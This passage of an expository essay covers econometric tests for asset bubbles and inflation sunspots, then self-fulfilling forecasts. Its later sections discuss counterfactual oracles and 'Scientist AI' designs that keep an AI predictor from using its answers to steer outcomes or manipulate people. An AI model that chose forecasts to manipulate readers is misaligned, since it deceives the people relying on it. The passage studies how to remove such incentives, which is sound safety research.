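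In this case the dividend increase eventually shows that the price rise was not a bubble. But suppose the increase depends on a project that has a 10% chance of failing each year, and that success would raise the dividend to about 7.34. The price then follows the same path as the fragile bubble. If the project fails in year 4, the price drops back to 100 and the dividend never changes, so even a complete record of prices and dividends would look like that of a burst bubble.

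Gürkaynak (2005), in *Econometric Tests of Asset Price Bubbles*, gives the standard example of a peso problem, a tax change that investors think possible but that never happens. Even a century of annual data may contain too few such events for a tester to allow for them. Every test below therefore relies on an assumption about fundamentals that the tester cannot observe.

### Estimating the bubble directly

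Robert Flood and Peter Garber (1980) ran the first formal test using data from the German hyperinflation of the early 1920s. They used a money demand equation like the one in McCallum's model, which determines how fast a bubble in the price level must grow. With α at −4, for example, the bubble would grow by 25% a month. Flood and Garber estimated the equation together with the bubble's starting size, and could not reject a starting size of zero.

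This test is weak because a bubble term is tiny for most of the sample and enormous at the end. At 25% growth a month, the last six months of a three-year sample contain 93% of the term's sum of squares, so a few observations largely decide the result and adding earlier months barely helps. The test also depends on correctly modeling how Germans expected the money supply to change. If they expected the government to print money faster, prices would have risen early because of fundamentals rather than a bubble.

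Tests on share prices could use longer records. In 1981 Robert Shiller showed that American share prices varied far more than later dividends seemed to justify, and some economists suggested bubbles as the reason. Gürkaynak explains that this volatility doesn't imply a bubble. A tester never observes all future dividends, so later versions of the test use the last observed price in place of the missing ones. That price includes any rational bubble, so the test's limit on price volatility holds even when there is one. If prices break the limit, the cause must be something else, such as changes in the return investors require.

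### Two estimates of one number

Kenneth West (1987) designed a test that could, in principle, distinguish a bubble from a faulty model. It estimates in two ways how much a share's price rises when its dividend rises.

The indirect estimate combines the discount rate with the persistence of dividends. The discount rate comes from comparing this year's price with next year's price plus dividend. This works even in a bubble, because holders of a rational bubble still earn the normal return on average. The persistence comes from the dividend's history. If the discount rate is 5% and half of each dividend deviation carries over to the next year, the fundamental price should rise by 1.82 for each extra 1 of dividend, as calculated earlier. The direct estimate comes from regressing prices on dividends. If the share price also contains a bubble that tends to be 1 higher whenever the dividend is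 1 higher, the regression gives about 2.82. A gap between the two estimates suggests a bubble, provided the discount rate and dividend equations pass their checks.

West found a significant gap in American data, but later work weakened the result. Dezbakhsh and Demirguc-Kunt showed that his procedure rejects too often in small samples, and they found no bubble with an alternative test. When West let the discount rate vary, the evidence disappeared in one of his two main versions of the test. Flood, Hodrick and Kaplan found that his pricing equation passed its checks when investors held shares for one year but failed when they held them for two. A small error in the equation can go unnoticed over one year and grow large over the long horizon that determines a fundamental price. West's test also misses any bubble unrelated to dividends, including both bubbles in the first section.

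### Looking for explosive growth

Behzad Diba and Herschel Grossman (1988) looked instead for a property that bubbles have and ordinary fundamentals lack. The steady bubble of 10 grows by 0.50 in its first year, 0.525 in its second and 0.551 in its third. Those changes grow by 5% a year, and so do the changes in the changes. By contrast, taking changes once or twice makes most economic series stationary, which means that they keep returning to a fixed average. If taking changes once makes both dividends and prices stationary, prices do not contain a steadily growing bubble. Without a bubble, prices should also stay close to a fixed multiple of dividends in the long run. At 5% interest that multiple is 20, so the price minus 20 times the dividend should be stationary.

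American share prices passed both checks. Diba and Grossman allowed for unobserved fundamentals, but only if these were at least as stable as dividends. The foreseen dividend increase violates that condition because its effect on the price grows by 5% a year until the increase occurs.

They also argued that a rational bubble can never start after the first day of trading. If the bubble is zero today, next year's bubble must average zero. It cannot be negative, because a negative bubble would eventually drive the price below zero. Since it must average zero and cannot be negative, it cannot be positive either. This contradicts Whelan's remark that a new bubble can begin after an old one bursts.

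George Evans, who also proposed E-stability, found a way around the argument in 1991. His bubble never falls all the way to zero. It grows slowly while it is small, then faster once it passes a threshold, and from then on it may collapse in any period to a small positive value and start again. On average it still earns the required return. Evans simulated prices with such bubbles and applied Diba and Grossman's tests:

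| Chance that a large bubble survives each period | How the tests performed |
|---|---|
| Close to 100% | Detected the bubble reliably |
| 95% | Missed it more often than not |
| Below 75% | Almost never detected it |

The collapses hide the explosion. Tests of this kind usually regress the change in a series on its previous level:

change in y(t) = constant + β·y(t−1) + noise

A negative β means the series tends to return to its average, zero means it follows a random walk, and a positive β means it explodes. Ten years of growth in the fragile share bubble give a β of exactly 0.167. If the bubble bursts in year 11 and the analyst includes that year, β drops to −0.67, which looks like a strong tendency to return to the average.

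Some economists responded with tests that treat a bubble's growth and collapse as separate regimes with their own equations. *Avoiding the Pitfalls*, a Bank of Canada study that repeated Evans's simulations, found that these tests often detect collapsing bubbles for some parameter values but not for others. According to Gürkaynak, one such test finds bubbles in an American share index, while another, which lets the chance of a collapse depend on the bubble's size, finds none in the same index.

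### The recursive test

The method most in use today runs the same regression on many stretches of data, so that some of them contain only the growth phase. Phillips, Shi and Yu (2013), in *Testing for Multiple Bubbles 1*, describe the procedure, which works as follows:

1. Choose a series, usually the price divided by the dividend, and a minimum window. Phillips and colleagues used 36 months from a record of 1,680.
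2. Pick a month and run the regression on every stretch of data that ends in that month and is at least as long as the minimum window. For each stretch, divide the estimated β by its standard error, and keep the largest result.
3. Simulate random walks of the same length to find the value that this result exceeds only 5% of the time when nothing is explosive.
4. Repeat this for each month. An episode starts in the first month above the threshold and ends in the first later month below it, as long as it lasts for some minimum time.
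5. To test whether the record contains any explosive episode at all, take the largest monthly result and compare it with a higher threshold.

The last threshold has to be higher because searching more windows raises the chance of a false positive. With 400 observations and a minimum window of a tenth of the sample, it is 2.21, compared with 1.50 under an older version of the test in which every window begins with the first observation. Each month's result uses only data available by then, so central banks can run the test as a warning system.

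Phillips and colleagues applied the new test to the S&P 500 from 1871 to 2010. It detected the period around the crash of 1929, the boom of 1954, the months before October 1987, the dot-com boom and the subprime crisis. The older version of the test found only two episodes and missed the subprime crisis. But the new test also flagged the banking panic of 1907 and the crash of 1974, when prices were falling. A rational bubble cannot be negative, so the test evidently also responds to other kinds of runaway movement.

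A rejection shows only that the series grew or fell in a way that a random walk rarely does. To conclude that there was a bubble, a tester must also assume that no fundamental, observed or unobserved, could have behaved that way. Phillips and colleagues state this condition and acknowledge that a changing discount rate can make prices explosive for a while. They therefore often use the term "exuberance", which may or may not be rational.

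### AI shares and the dot-com boom

The extra assumption is least safe for new technologies. In *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated share prices with no bubble. In their simulations, a new technology raises dividend growth for some years and then matures. Investors foresee the growth, so prices accelerate before most of the dividends arrive. A test with a 5% error rate should have detected a bubble in 5% of these samples. The recursive test detected one in 93% of them when applied to prices and in all of them when applied to price-dividend ratios.

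Their remedy is to estimate how share prices relate to productivity, investment in information technology and patents during an earlier, calmer period. They use that relationship to predict prices during the boom, then apply the test to the difference between actual and predicted prices. For the dot-com boom, they estimated the relationship on data from 1975 to 1990. The ordinary test on the NASDAQ index gave a statistic of 2.199, just above the 5% threshold of 2.175, with explosive episodes in May 1996 and from November 1999 to March 2000. After the adjustment, only the episode from December 1999 to March 2000 remained. For the AI rally of 2020 to 2025, the adjusted test found no explosive behaviour in the index but still gave signals for Tesla and Apple.

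The AI result is weaker than the dot-com result because a share boom can itself raise investment and patenting. Firms with expensive shares find it easier to raise money. Suppose a bubble adds 10 to prices and also raises the technology measures enough to add 6 to the predicted price. The test can then detect only the remaining 4. Chen and colleagues conclude that this feedback could have hidden a bubble in AI shares, but is unlikely to have produced the dot-com result. They also found that the estimated relationship between prices and technology was unstable in both periods, which weakens both results.

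Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, address a different source of false alarms. Share prices become more volatile during booms and around major news, and tests that assume constant volatility can misclassify this as explosive growth. Their test allows volatility to change over time and uses separate thresholds for the start and end of an episode. It finds explosive episodes in Tesla from June 2020 to March 2021 and in Nvidia from January to August 2024. In the current cycle, it finds particularly strong signals for Alphabet and the chipmaker TSMC. The older test often flags more firms.

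These findings conflict less than they seem to. Sarkar and Wells test prices without subtracting any estimate of fundamentals, so they can show that Nvidia's price grew explosively but not that its expected profits failed to justify it. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), which evaluates the AI boom by several methods, makes the same point about recursive tests in general. An advantage of these tests is that they date an episode by a fixed rule, which is harder to adjust to fit the outcome than an explanation given after a crash.

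Flood and Hodrick (1989), in *Testable Implications of Indeterminacies in Models with Rational Expectations*, concluded that existing tests had not established that rational bubbles exist. Gürkaynak wrote in 2005 that for almost every paper that finds a bubble, another fits the data equally well without one by relaxing an assumption about fundamentals. For example, John Driffill and Martin Sola replaced Froot and Obstfeld's bubble, which depends only on dividends, with dividends that switch between two growth regimes, and their model fit about as well. Rejecting a simple model of fundamentals is still useful because it shows which model failed and gives a reason to look more closely at a price, but it is a poor basis for claiming that the price is wrong by some amount.

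### Leases of 700 years and more

*No-Bubble Condition* (2016), by Stefano Giglio, Matteo Maggiori and Johannes Stroebel, tests for bubbles without modelling fundamentals. In Britain and Singapore, some buyers own a home for ever (a freehold), while others buy a lease that can last for centuries. A lease is worth nothing on the day it expires, so nobody could rationally pay more than its rental value just before then. The same reasoning applies at each earlier date, so a lease can never contain a rational bubble, whereas a freehold can because it never expires.

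Freeholds and leaseholds provide the same housing until the lease ends, so both prices rise together if buyers privately expect higher rents or accept a lower return. A freehold should cost more only because of a bubble or the value of rents after the lease ends, and that value is negligible for very long leases. In earlier work, the same economists found that 100-year leases sell for over 10% less than freeholds. If rents after the first century make up 12% of a freehold's value, and the same proportion applies to each later century, rents after year 700 are worth 0.12⁷ of the total, less than one part in a million.

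A comparison of otherwise similar homes showed no price difference between freeholds and leases with more than 700 years left, even at times and places where people suspected a housing bubble. This is probably not because buyers ignore lease length, since 100-year leases sold at a discount.

This is stronger evidence against a rational bubble than any test on share prices, but only for the kind of bubble that needs an endless future. Both prices would have been too high by the same proportion if buyers were too optimistic about rents, or if they expected to resell either kind of home to someone more optimistic and didn't think centuries ahead. Few assets come in two versions that differ only in when they expire, so the comparison can't be repeated for a stock like Nvidia.

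### Estimating the Federal Reserve's rule

Economists usually test for sunspots in inflation by estimating whether the central bank raised its interest rate by more than one percentage point for each point of inflation, as the Taylor principle requires. Richard Clarida, Jordi Galí and Mark Gertler (2000) estimated the Federal Reserve's response to expected inflation, using earlier values of inflation, interest rates and other variables to represent what it could have known. Their estimate was 0.83 for the years before Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979 and 2.15 afterwards. They concluded that self-fulfilling inflation had been possible in the 1970s, though an estimate below one does not show that any occurred.

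Thomas Lubik and Frank Schorfheide (2004) estimated a full New Keynesian model that allowed for either one stable solution (determinacy) or many (indeterminacy). They found that US data from before 1979 fitted the indeterminate version better, and data from after 1982 fitted the determinate one better. In *Indeterminacy and Forecastability*, Fujiwara and Hirose (2011) use a one-equation example to show what such a test can detect. If all fundamental shocks are unpredictable, outcomes are persistent only when the model is indeterminate, so unexplained persistence counts as evidence of indeterminacy.

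An economy open to sunspots can be easier to predict than one that excludes them. Fujiwara and Hirose used Lubik and Schorfheide's model to forecast inflation a year ahead from 1960 to 1979. The typical error was 2.81 percentage points with a slope of 0.95, which allows sunspots, and 3.45 with a slope of 1.05, which rules them out. The extra persistence helped the forecasts more than the sunspots hurt them. With sunspots three and a half times as large, the error rose to 4.07.

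### Two economies with the same data

Andreas Beyer and Roger Farmer objected that a determinate model and an indeterminate one can produce identical data, in which case no test can tell them apart without further assumptions. Economists call such models observationally equivalent. The two-equation model of the Taylor principle is enough to show how this happens:

| | Sunspot economy | Determinate economy |
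|---|---|---|
| Slope of the bank's rule | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| What moves inflation | Coin tosses | Policy shocks, 80% of which carry over to the next quarter |
| Share of inflation that carries over | 80% | 80% |
| Interest rate for each extra point of inflation | 0.8 points | 0.8 points |

In the determinate economy, inflation equals −v/(1.5 − 0.8), so the policy shock v is −0.7 times inflation. The bank's rule then gives an interest rate of 1.5 − 0.7 = 0.8 points for each point of inflation. If the shocks to inflation are equally large, the two economies have the same history, and regressing the interest rate on inflation gives 0.8 in both. In the determinate economy, the 0.8 is the persistence of the policy shocks, not the slope of the bank's rule. This is why Cochrane objects to estimated policy rules.

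Lubik and Schorfheide's model rules out the second economy by assuming, perhaps wrongly, that policy shocks do not persist. Vansteenberghe points to a footnote in which Taylor, estimating his own rule across different eras, called the persistence of its errors "very large". Persistence could also come from habits in spending or from firms that adjust prices slowly. When a model attributes more of the persistence to such causes, less of it counts as evidence of sunspots.

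The example cannot explain every estimate. Clarida, Galí and Gertler's estimate of 0.83 could be the persistence of policy shocks when the true slope is 2, but their estimate of 2.15 could not, because shocks that persistent would grow without limit. So the data must reflect more than these two equations. Several economists have shown that the slope can be estimated in richer models, such as those that assume inflation has its own inertia or restrict how policy shocks behave. Carlos Carvalho and colleagues argue that the bias is small in practice because policy shocks explain little of the movement in inflation and output. But part of their argument assumes a slope above one, so it cannot establish that the slope was above one.

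### Where the estimates stand

Even economists who accept that the rule can be estimated disagree about the 1970s. Athanasios Orphanides used the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts from the time instead of revised data, and found a strong response to expected inflation both before and after 1979. He argued that policy failed because officials thought the economy was much further below capacity than it was. Jean Boivin let the response change gradually and found it weak only in the later 1970s, so an average over the whole period before 1979 may not match the policy followed at any point in it.

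Sophocles Mavroeidis (2010) used methods that stay valid when the data contain little information. The evidence for a weak response before 1979 held up fairly well, but for the period after 1979 he could not rule out a slope on either side of one. Successful policy may be part of the reason, because a bank that keeps expected inflation steady leaves little variation from which to estimate its response. Mavroeidis warns, however, that an imprecise estimate is not evidence that policy was good.

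The conclusion about sunspots also depends on how long people expected the weak policy to last. Using Lubik and Schorfheide's estimates, Barthélemy and Marx calculate that the 1970s were indeterminate only if people gave the policy at least a 93% to 94% chance of continuing each quarter, which means they expected it to last about four more years on average. The published estimates do not show whether people expected this.

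In a 2026 review of seventy years of this work, Vansteenberghe finds that conclusions about determinacy have varied with the model and with assumptions about people's beliefs, and that no study design measures how a central bank would respond on a path that never occurs. Some newer studies estimate the rule that the public thinks the bank follows. Michael Bauer, Carolin Pflueger and Adi Sunderam do this by comparing professional forecasters, since those who expect higher inflation should also expect higher interest rates if they believe the bank will react. In 2022 the perceived response to inflation rose only after the Federal Reserve had begun raising rates, which suggests that forecasters learned the rule by watching what the Fed did.

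These economists stress that the perceived rule may differ from the bank's own. For sunspots, though, the perceived rule is arguably more relevant, because whether an arbitrary inflation forecast survives depends on how people believe the bank would respond.

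## Defining fundamentals when the forecast is itself a cause

Most of the forecasts discussed so far were made by many investors or shopkeepers, none of whom could move the market alone. The problem was to work out which belief they would come to share. A forecaster whom everybody reads can settle that by announcing a number. Suppose the forecaster announces that an event has probability p, and people's responses make the probability g(p), where g is called the reaction function. The announcement is correct only if g(p) = p, which means that p is a fixed point of g.

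### Whether a correct announcement exists

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible. People react to a forecast and make it wrong, the forecaster publishes a new one that allows for their reaction, people react to that, and so on endlessly. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied that a correct forecast exists as long as the outcome is bounded and g is continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps. Herbert Simon published the same argument that year for election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leading candidate or the underdog.

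Both papers used a theorem from topology, but Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in *Performative Prediction* that a drawing is enough for a single probability. The drawing is a square with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. Correct forecasts lie on the diagonal. The curve g starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. Anyone who draws g without lifting the pencil or leaving the square must touch the diagonal.

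The argument holds even if the revisions never end. Suppose drivers avoid a road when a traffic service predicts a jam, so that g(p) = 1 − p. A forecast of 0.2 leads to a jam with probability 0.8, a revised forecast of 0.8 leads to one with probability 0.2, and the revisions alternate between the two values forever. A forecast of 0.5 would still have been correct. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Grunberg and Modigliani complained that the philosopher Roger Buck had started from the endless revisions and misunderstood their theorem.

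Continuity is a strong assumption. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites Richard Henshel's criticism that smooth reaction functions misrepresent social life and that the theorem therefore rarely applies. Suppose a startup succeeds with probability 0.6, but a rival enters the market if the published forecast is 0.5 or more, which cuts the probability to 0.4. Any forecast below 0.5 is then too low and any other forecast is too high, so no forecast is correct.

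Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, avoids this problem by letting the forecaster randomise. If the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between announcing 0.499 and 0.5, the startup succeeds half the time, and anyone who rounds the forecasts to two decimal places will find them accurate. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can efficiently learn to pass a chosen set of accuracy tests of this kind however people react, even if g has jumps, whereas the 1954 papers showed only that a correct forecast exists. But he also shows that forecasts can pass such tests and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

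The rival's case poses a problem for a ban on extraneous variables, because the forecaster needs the coin, which is extraneous. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found another limit on existence. In a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

Even when a correct number exists, the forecaster has to know g to calculate it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that this includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast, since a half-believed forecast has a different fixed point from a fully believed one. It also distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers.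 Hermits make g slope downwards, so it can cross the diagonal only once, while trackers make it slope upwards, so it can cross several times.

### Three correct answers for one founder

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives an example with three crossings. A founder asks an AI system how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how hard everyone works and how much money arrives. The reaction function is

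g(p) = p + (p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(−25p/12 − 25/36)

The second term is zero at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, so those three forecasts are correct once announced. The resulting success probability is lower than the forecast for forecasts between 0.1 and 0.8, and higher for those between 0.8 and 0.9. For example, announcing 0.5 leads to a success probability of about 0.42.

| Correct forecast | Slope of g | Average squared error | Correct forecast if g is 0.01 higher everywhere |
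|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 1.17 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.93 |

Counting explosive roots doesn't help here because the founder's question has no path through time that could explode, and a probability always stays between 0 and 1. E-stability excludes 0.8, where the slope is above 1. If the forecaster starts at 0.79 and keeps revising its forecast to match the outcome, the forecast falls to 0.1. Starting from 0.81, it rises to 0.9. But both 0.1 and 0.9 are E-stable, and they have the same average squared error, so a forecaster rewarded for accuracy has no reason to prefer one to the other.

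That leaves the ban on extraneous variables. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin and announces 0.9 if it lands heads and 0.1 if it lands tails. Either forecast is correct, but the forecaster's rule uses the coin, which affects the startup only through the forecast. The minimal state variable criterion excludes this rule, as it excludes the sunspots in earlier examples.

It does not exclude a forecaster that always announces 0.9 or one that always announces 0.1. Both use only the facts about the startup that determine g. If those facts improve and raise g by 0.01 everywhere, each forecast changes, as the last column of the table shows. The middle one falls, which is another reason to distrust it. All three forecasts depend only on fundamentals, yet the choice among them is as arbitrary as the size of a share bubble.

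McCallum's linearity requirement excluded Froot and Obstfeld's bubble, but it excludes neither a constant forecast of 0.1 nor one of 0.9, because both are linear.

### Increasing the influence from zero

McCallum also chose among solutions with a continuity requirement, under which a solution must change smoothly as the influence of expectations passes through zero. He wrote it for linear models of markets. The following calculation adapts it to Heitzig's founder as an illustration, and is neither McCallum's nor Heitzig's.

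Let b be the no-influence baseline, the probability of success if nobody hears or heeds a forecast. Let λ be the forecast's influence, which could be the share of people who heed it. A correct forecast must then satisfy

p = (1 − λ)·b + λ·g(p)

When λ is 0, the only solution is b. When λ is 1, the solutions are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. To apply the continuity requirement, we start at b, raise λ gradually and see which of the three the solution reaches. Heitzig sets the baseline at 0.4, and the other two columns show the results for other baselines.

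| Influence λ | Baseline 0.4 | Baseline 0.85 | Baseline 0.79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.850 | 0.790 |
| 0.25 | 0.370 | 0.852 | 0.789 |
| 0.5 | 0.317 | 0.855 | 0.788 |
| 0.75 | 0.228 | 0.863 | 0.776 |
| 0.9 | 0.156 | 0.879 | No smooth continuation |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.900 | No smooth continuation |

With a baseline of 0.4, the path leads smoothly to 0.1. The two optimistic solutions do not exist until λ reaches about 0.99, so they depend on nearly everyone heeding the forecast. With a baseline of 0.85, the path leads to 0.9. Continuity picks out one answer in both cases, and the choice seems sensible because a startup that would probably have failed without a forecast gets the low one, while a startup that would probably have succeeded gets the high one.

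The method fails with a baseline of 0.79. As λ rises to about 0.78, the solution falls to about 0.745, where the path folds back on itself. If λ rises any further, the only remaining solution is near 0.47. The solution must therefore drop suddenly by about 27 percentage points, which is the kind of jump the requirement was meant to exclude, before moving smoothly to 0.1 as λ continues to rise. The same thing happens for every baseline between about 0.777 and 0.8. A rule is most needed in these cases, because a small error in the estimated baseline could move it across 0.8 and change the answer from 0.1 to 0.9.

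A deeper difficulty is that λ is not part of Heitzig's model. McCallum's equations already contain a parameter for the influence of expectations, but here somebody has to decide what partial influence means. Suppose keen investors heed the forecast first and rivals heed it last, so that a forecast with partial influence helps the startup more than the formula above implies. Adding 0.9·λ(1 − λ) to the right-hand side has this effect. The extra term is zero at λ = 0 and λ = 1, so the baseline is still 0.4 and the final solutions are still 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. But the path from 0.4 now rises to about 0.855 at λ = 0.5 and ends smoothly at 0.9.

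Continuity therefore selects an answer only after someone has specified a baseline and a way of increasing the forecast's influence. A convention, such as always using the simple weighted average, can perhaps settle how to increase the influence. The baseline is harder to specify because it has to describe a world in which the forecast has no effect.

### The answer if nobody reads it

One proposal is to announce the baseline itself. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed a "counterfactual oracle", a question-answering AI that chooses each answer as if it expected nobody to read it. They were concerned that a powerful system might use its answers to manipulate people.

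In this design, a separate subsystem sometimes erases the answer before anyone sees it, and the oracle is scored only when that happens. Its best strategy is always to predict what would happen if its answer were erased. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that this removes the incentive for self-fulfilling prophecies because what happens after people read an answer doesn't affect the oracle's score. In the founder's case, the oracle would gain nothing by choosing 0.9 over 0.1, and would report 0.4.

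Erasures also give the forecaster real observations of the baseline, but they leave some questions unanswered. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the model that the system uses for planning. Every question can then be answered, but the baseline depends on how well that model represents a world without the forecast. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar suggestion for its proposed "Scientist AI", a system that predicts and explains without pursuing goals. The system could make predictions for an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no effect, so that an election forecast, for instance, would not account for its own influence on voters.

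Heitzig objects that such an answer describes a situation the reader is not in. It assumes that nobody reads it, but the founder knew when she asked that she would. The example supports his objection, since the probability of success falls to 0.31 if she and her investors read 0.4 and believe it. A counterfactual oracle can therefore be wrong every time someone uses its answer, even if all its erased answers were correct.

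How much this matters depends on the question. With a baseline of 0.85, the announcement changes the probability only to about 0.855, so the counterfactual answer is nearly correct. Sometimes people want a forecast that their own reaction will falsify. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* gives the example of asking an oracle to identify future risks. Someone who asks how likely a dam is to fail if nobody repairs it will be glad if the prediction turns out wrong. The founder may also find it useful to know that her chance would be 0.4 without a forecast, as long as she understands that this is not her chance now.

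"No influence" can also mean several things. The founder might never have had access to an oracle, or she might have asked one and learned that a machine had erased the reply. Heitzig's baseline is the reaction to an empty answer from the oracle, which he says one can read as a refusal. Investors could easily take a refusal as bad news, which would make this baseline lower than the one without oracle access. The continuation exercise can give different results for baselines of 0.79 and 0.81, so the choice of definition can decide which forecast counts as fundamental.

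### Treating the report as an intervention

A second approach keeps the forecast's effects but separates them from what the forecast reveals about its causes. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, require a later version of the Scientist AI to treat its published predictions as interventions. To estimate what would follow from announcing 0.9, it must assume that someone outside the system set the announcement to 0.9. This assumption can change its estimates of later events but not of earlier ones.

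Suppose half of all startups are strong and half are weak. Without a forecast, strong ones succeed 70% of the time and weak ones 10%, so the baseline for a startup of unknown type is 0.4. A forecast of 0.9 attracts money and raises either type's chance of success by 20 percentage points. In the past, only strong startups received that forecast, and 90% of them succeeded.

Announcing a forecast of 0.9 for a startup of unknown type brings in the money but doesn't make the startup strong, so the probability of success rises to 0.6, halfway between 0.9 and 0.3. A system that treats its own announcement as evidence would instead infer that the startup must be strong and so has a 90% chance of success, which makes the forecast appear to confirm itself. Treating the report as an intervention removes this false fixed point and gives the correct answer of 0.6. Heitzig notes that the distinction matters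 only if the system models the process that produces its reports. If someone hands it hypothetical reports to evaluate, both methods give the same result.

However, interventions do not remove the founder's three genuine fixed points. They give the function g, which assigns one probability of success to each possible announcement, such as 0.31 after an announcement of 0.4 and 0.9 after an announcement of 0.9. The system must still choose an announcement, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that several announcements, or none, may be consistent with their own effects. They leave that choice to a program that is separate from the predictor and follows audited criteria.

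This improves on asking a predictor for one self-consistent number, because the part that estimates probabilities no longer has to choose among outcomes. It is still an incomplete definition of fundamentals, because all three fixed points come from the same g. Calling g the fundamental would cover everything that matters about the startup and its investors, but it would not select one of the fixed points.

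### Counting the report as a state variable

The announcement could also go on the list of state variables. By the time investors act, it is known and fixed, like a firm's stock of machines. The rule for the outcome is then that the probability of success equals g(p), and anyone who has seen the announcement can use it to forecast correctly.

The announcement is also a fundamental if it affects the outcome directly. If investors respond to a forecast only because they expect others to, the forecast is closer to a sunspot. If a bank's rules forbid loans to any startup with a published forecast below 0.5, the forecast affects the startup directly, even if every banker considers it worthless. Many forecasts fall in between because they contain information their readers lacked. For example, the founder's investors may respond to a forecast of 0.1 because they think the system has detected a flaw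 in the business.

Counting the forecast as a fundamental would defeat the purpose of the ban. A forecaster could toss a coin to choose between announcing 0.9 and 0.1, then argue that the outcome depends only on the announcement, which is a fundamental. The coin would not appear in the rule for the outcome, even though it determines the announcement. To prevent this, the ban has to cover the forecaster's inputs as well as the variables that explain the outcome. Even then, a forecaster could still announce 0.9 every time.

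| Approach | Forecast for the founder | Probability of success after she reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Announce the baseline | 0.4 | 0.31 |
| Treat the report as an intervention and require consistency | 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 | The same as the forecast |
| Count the report as a state variable | Any p | g(p) |
| Follow the baseline with the simple weighted average | 0.1 | 0.1 |

### When earlier forecasts have shaped the fundamentals

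All of these approaches take the startup's present condition as given. But if the system has been making forecasts for years, its earlier forecasts will have affected that condition. Suppose two identical startups asked for forecasts last year. One received 0.9, raised money and hired good engineers, while the other received 0.1 and lost its best staff. Both forecasts were self-consistent. This year, the no-influence baseline might be 0.85 for the first startup and 0.4 for the second. Starting from these baselines, the simple weighted average leads to 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second.

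This year's forecasts use only fundamentals, and the engineers and money are real, but the difference between the startups comes entirely from an arbitrary choice last year. Similarly, in macroeconomic models, a factory built during a share bubble remains part of the capital stock after the bubble bursts, and the minimal state variable criterion treats it like any other factory. This may be a minor complication in a market, but when everybody repeatedly consults one forecaster, it allows an arbitrary forecast to become a fundamental.

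The basic model of performative prediction, the branch of machine learning that studies forecasts that influence outcomes, excludes this possibility by assumption. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, the model is stateless, which means that deploying the same predictor always produces the same data. Bengio and colleagues allow the effects of past predictions to enter later training data as ordinary observations, but forbid any training signal that rewards the predictor for those effects, so it has no incentive to cause them. A later predictor will still learn, correctly, that the first startup is now the better one.

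One could instead define the baseline as a world in which the system had never made any forecasts. This would remove the inherited advantage, but the forecaster would have to reconstruct years of history that nobody observed, and the answer would be even further from the founder's situation. If she started her company because of an earlier forecast, the company would not exist in that world.

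## Limiting a forecaster's influence so that one prediction is stable

A forecaster faces an arbitrary choice only when several forecasts would come true. One remedy is to weaken the forecast's effect until only one would, as a central bank does with expected inflation when it follows the Taylor principle. Machine-learning researchers have found a similar condition for a predictor that learns from outcomes it has influenced.

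### The retraining theorem

A bank that predicts loan defaults charges risky applicants a higher rate, which makes some of them more likely to default. When the bank retrains its model on the new defaults and deploys it, the data change again. A prediction is performatively stable if it is the best one for the data it brings about, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt proved in 2020 that retraining leads to exactly one stable prediction if predictions influence the data weakly enough.

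In the theorem a prediction, θ, can be a whole list of model parameters, but a single number is enough to explain it. The loss is the penalty for a wrong prediction. Three constants matter:

- **Sensitivity, ε.** When the prediction moves by one unit, the distribution of outcomes moves by at most ε. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which outcomes must shift to turn one distribution into the other.
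- **Strong convexity, γ.** The slope of the loss rises by at least γ for each unit by which the prediction rises. The loss curve is then a bowl without a flat bottom.
- **Smoothness, β.** That slope changes by at most β when the outcome moves by one unit. The original theorem sets the same limit for a one-unit move in the prediction.

If ε is below γ/β, retraining converges to a unique stable prediction from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to that prediction by at most εβ/γ. With squared error, (y − θ)², both γ and β equal 2, so ε must be below 1, meaning that outcomes must move by less than the prediction does.

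The proof compares two predictions that are a distance d apart. The outcomes they bring about differ by at most εd. Retraining on each set of outcomes gives two new predictions, each of which minimizes the loss on its own set. At the second new prediction, the slope of the second set's loss is zero, and the slope of the first set's loss is at most βεd. Since the slope of the first set's loss changes by at least γ per unit of distance, the first new prediction is at most βεd/γ away. Retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the two predictions by at most εβ/γ.

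Mathematicians call such a map a contraction when the factor is below 1. A contraction cannot have two stable predictions, because retraining would have to leave both unchanged and also bring them closer together. Each round of retraining also changes the prediction by less than the round before, so the prediction converges.

With a factor of 0.5, retraining removes 99% of the initial error in 7 rounds. It takes 44 rounds with a factor of 0.9 and 459 with a factor of 0.99, which is a long time if borrowers take years to react to each new model. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that no better guarantee is possible for plain retraining under these assumptions.

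### Uniqueness without convergence
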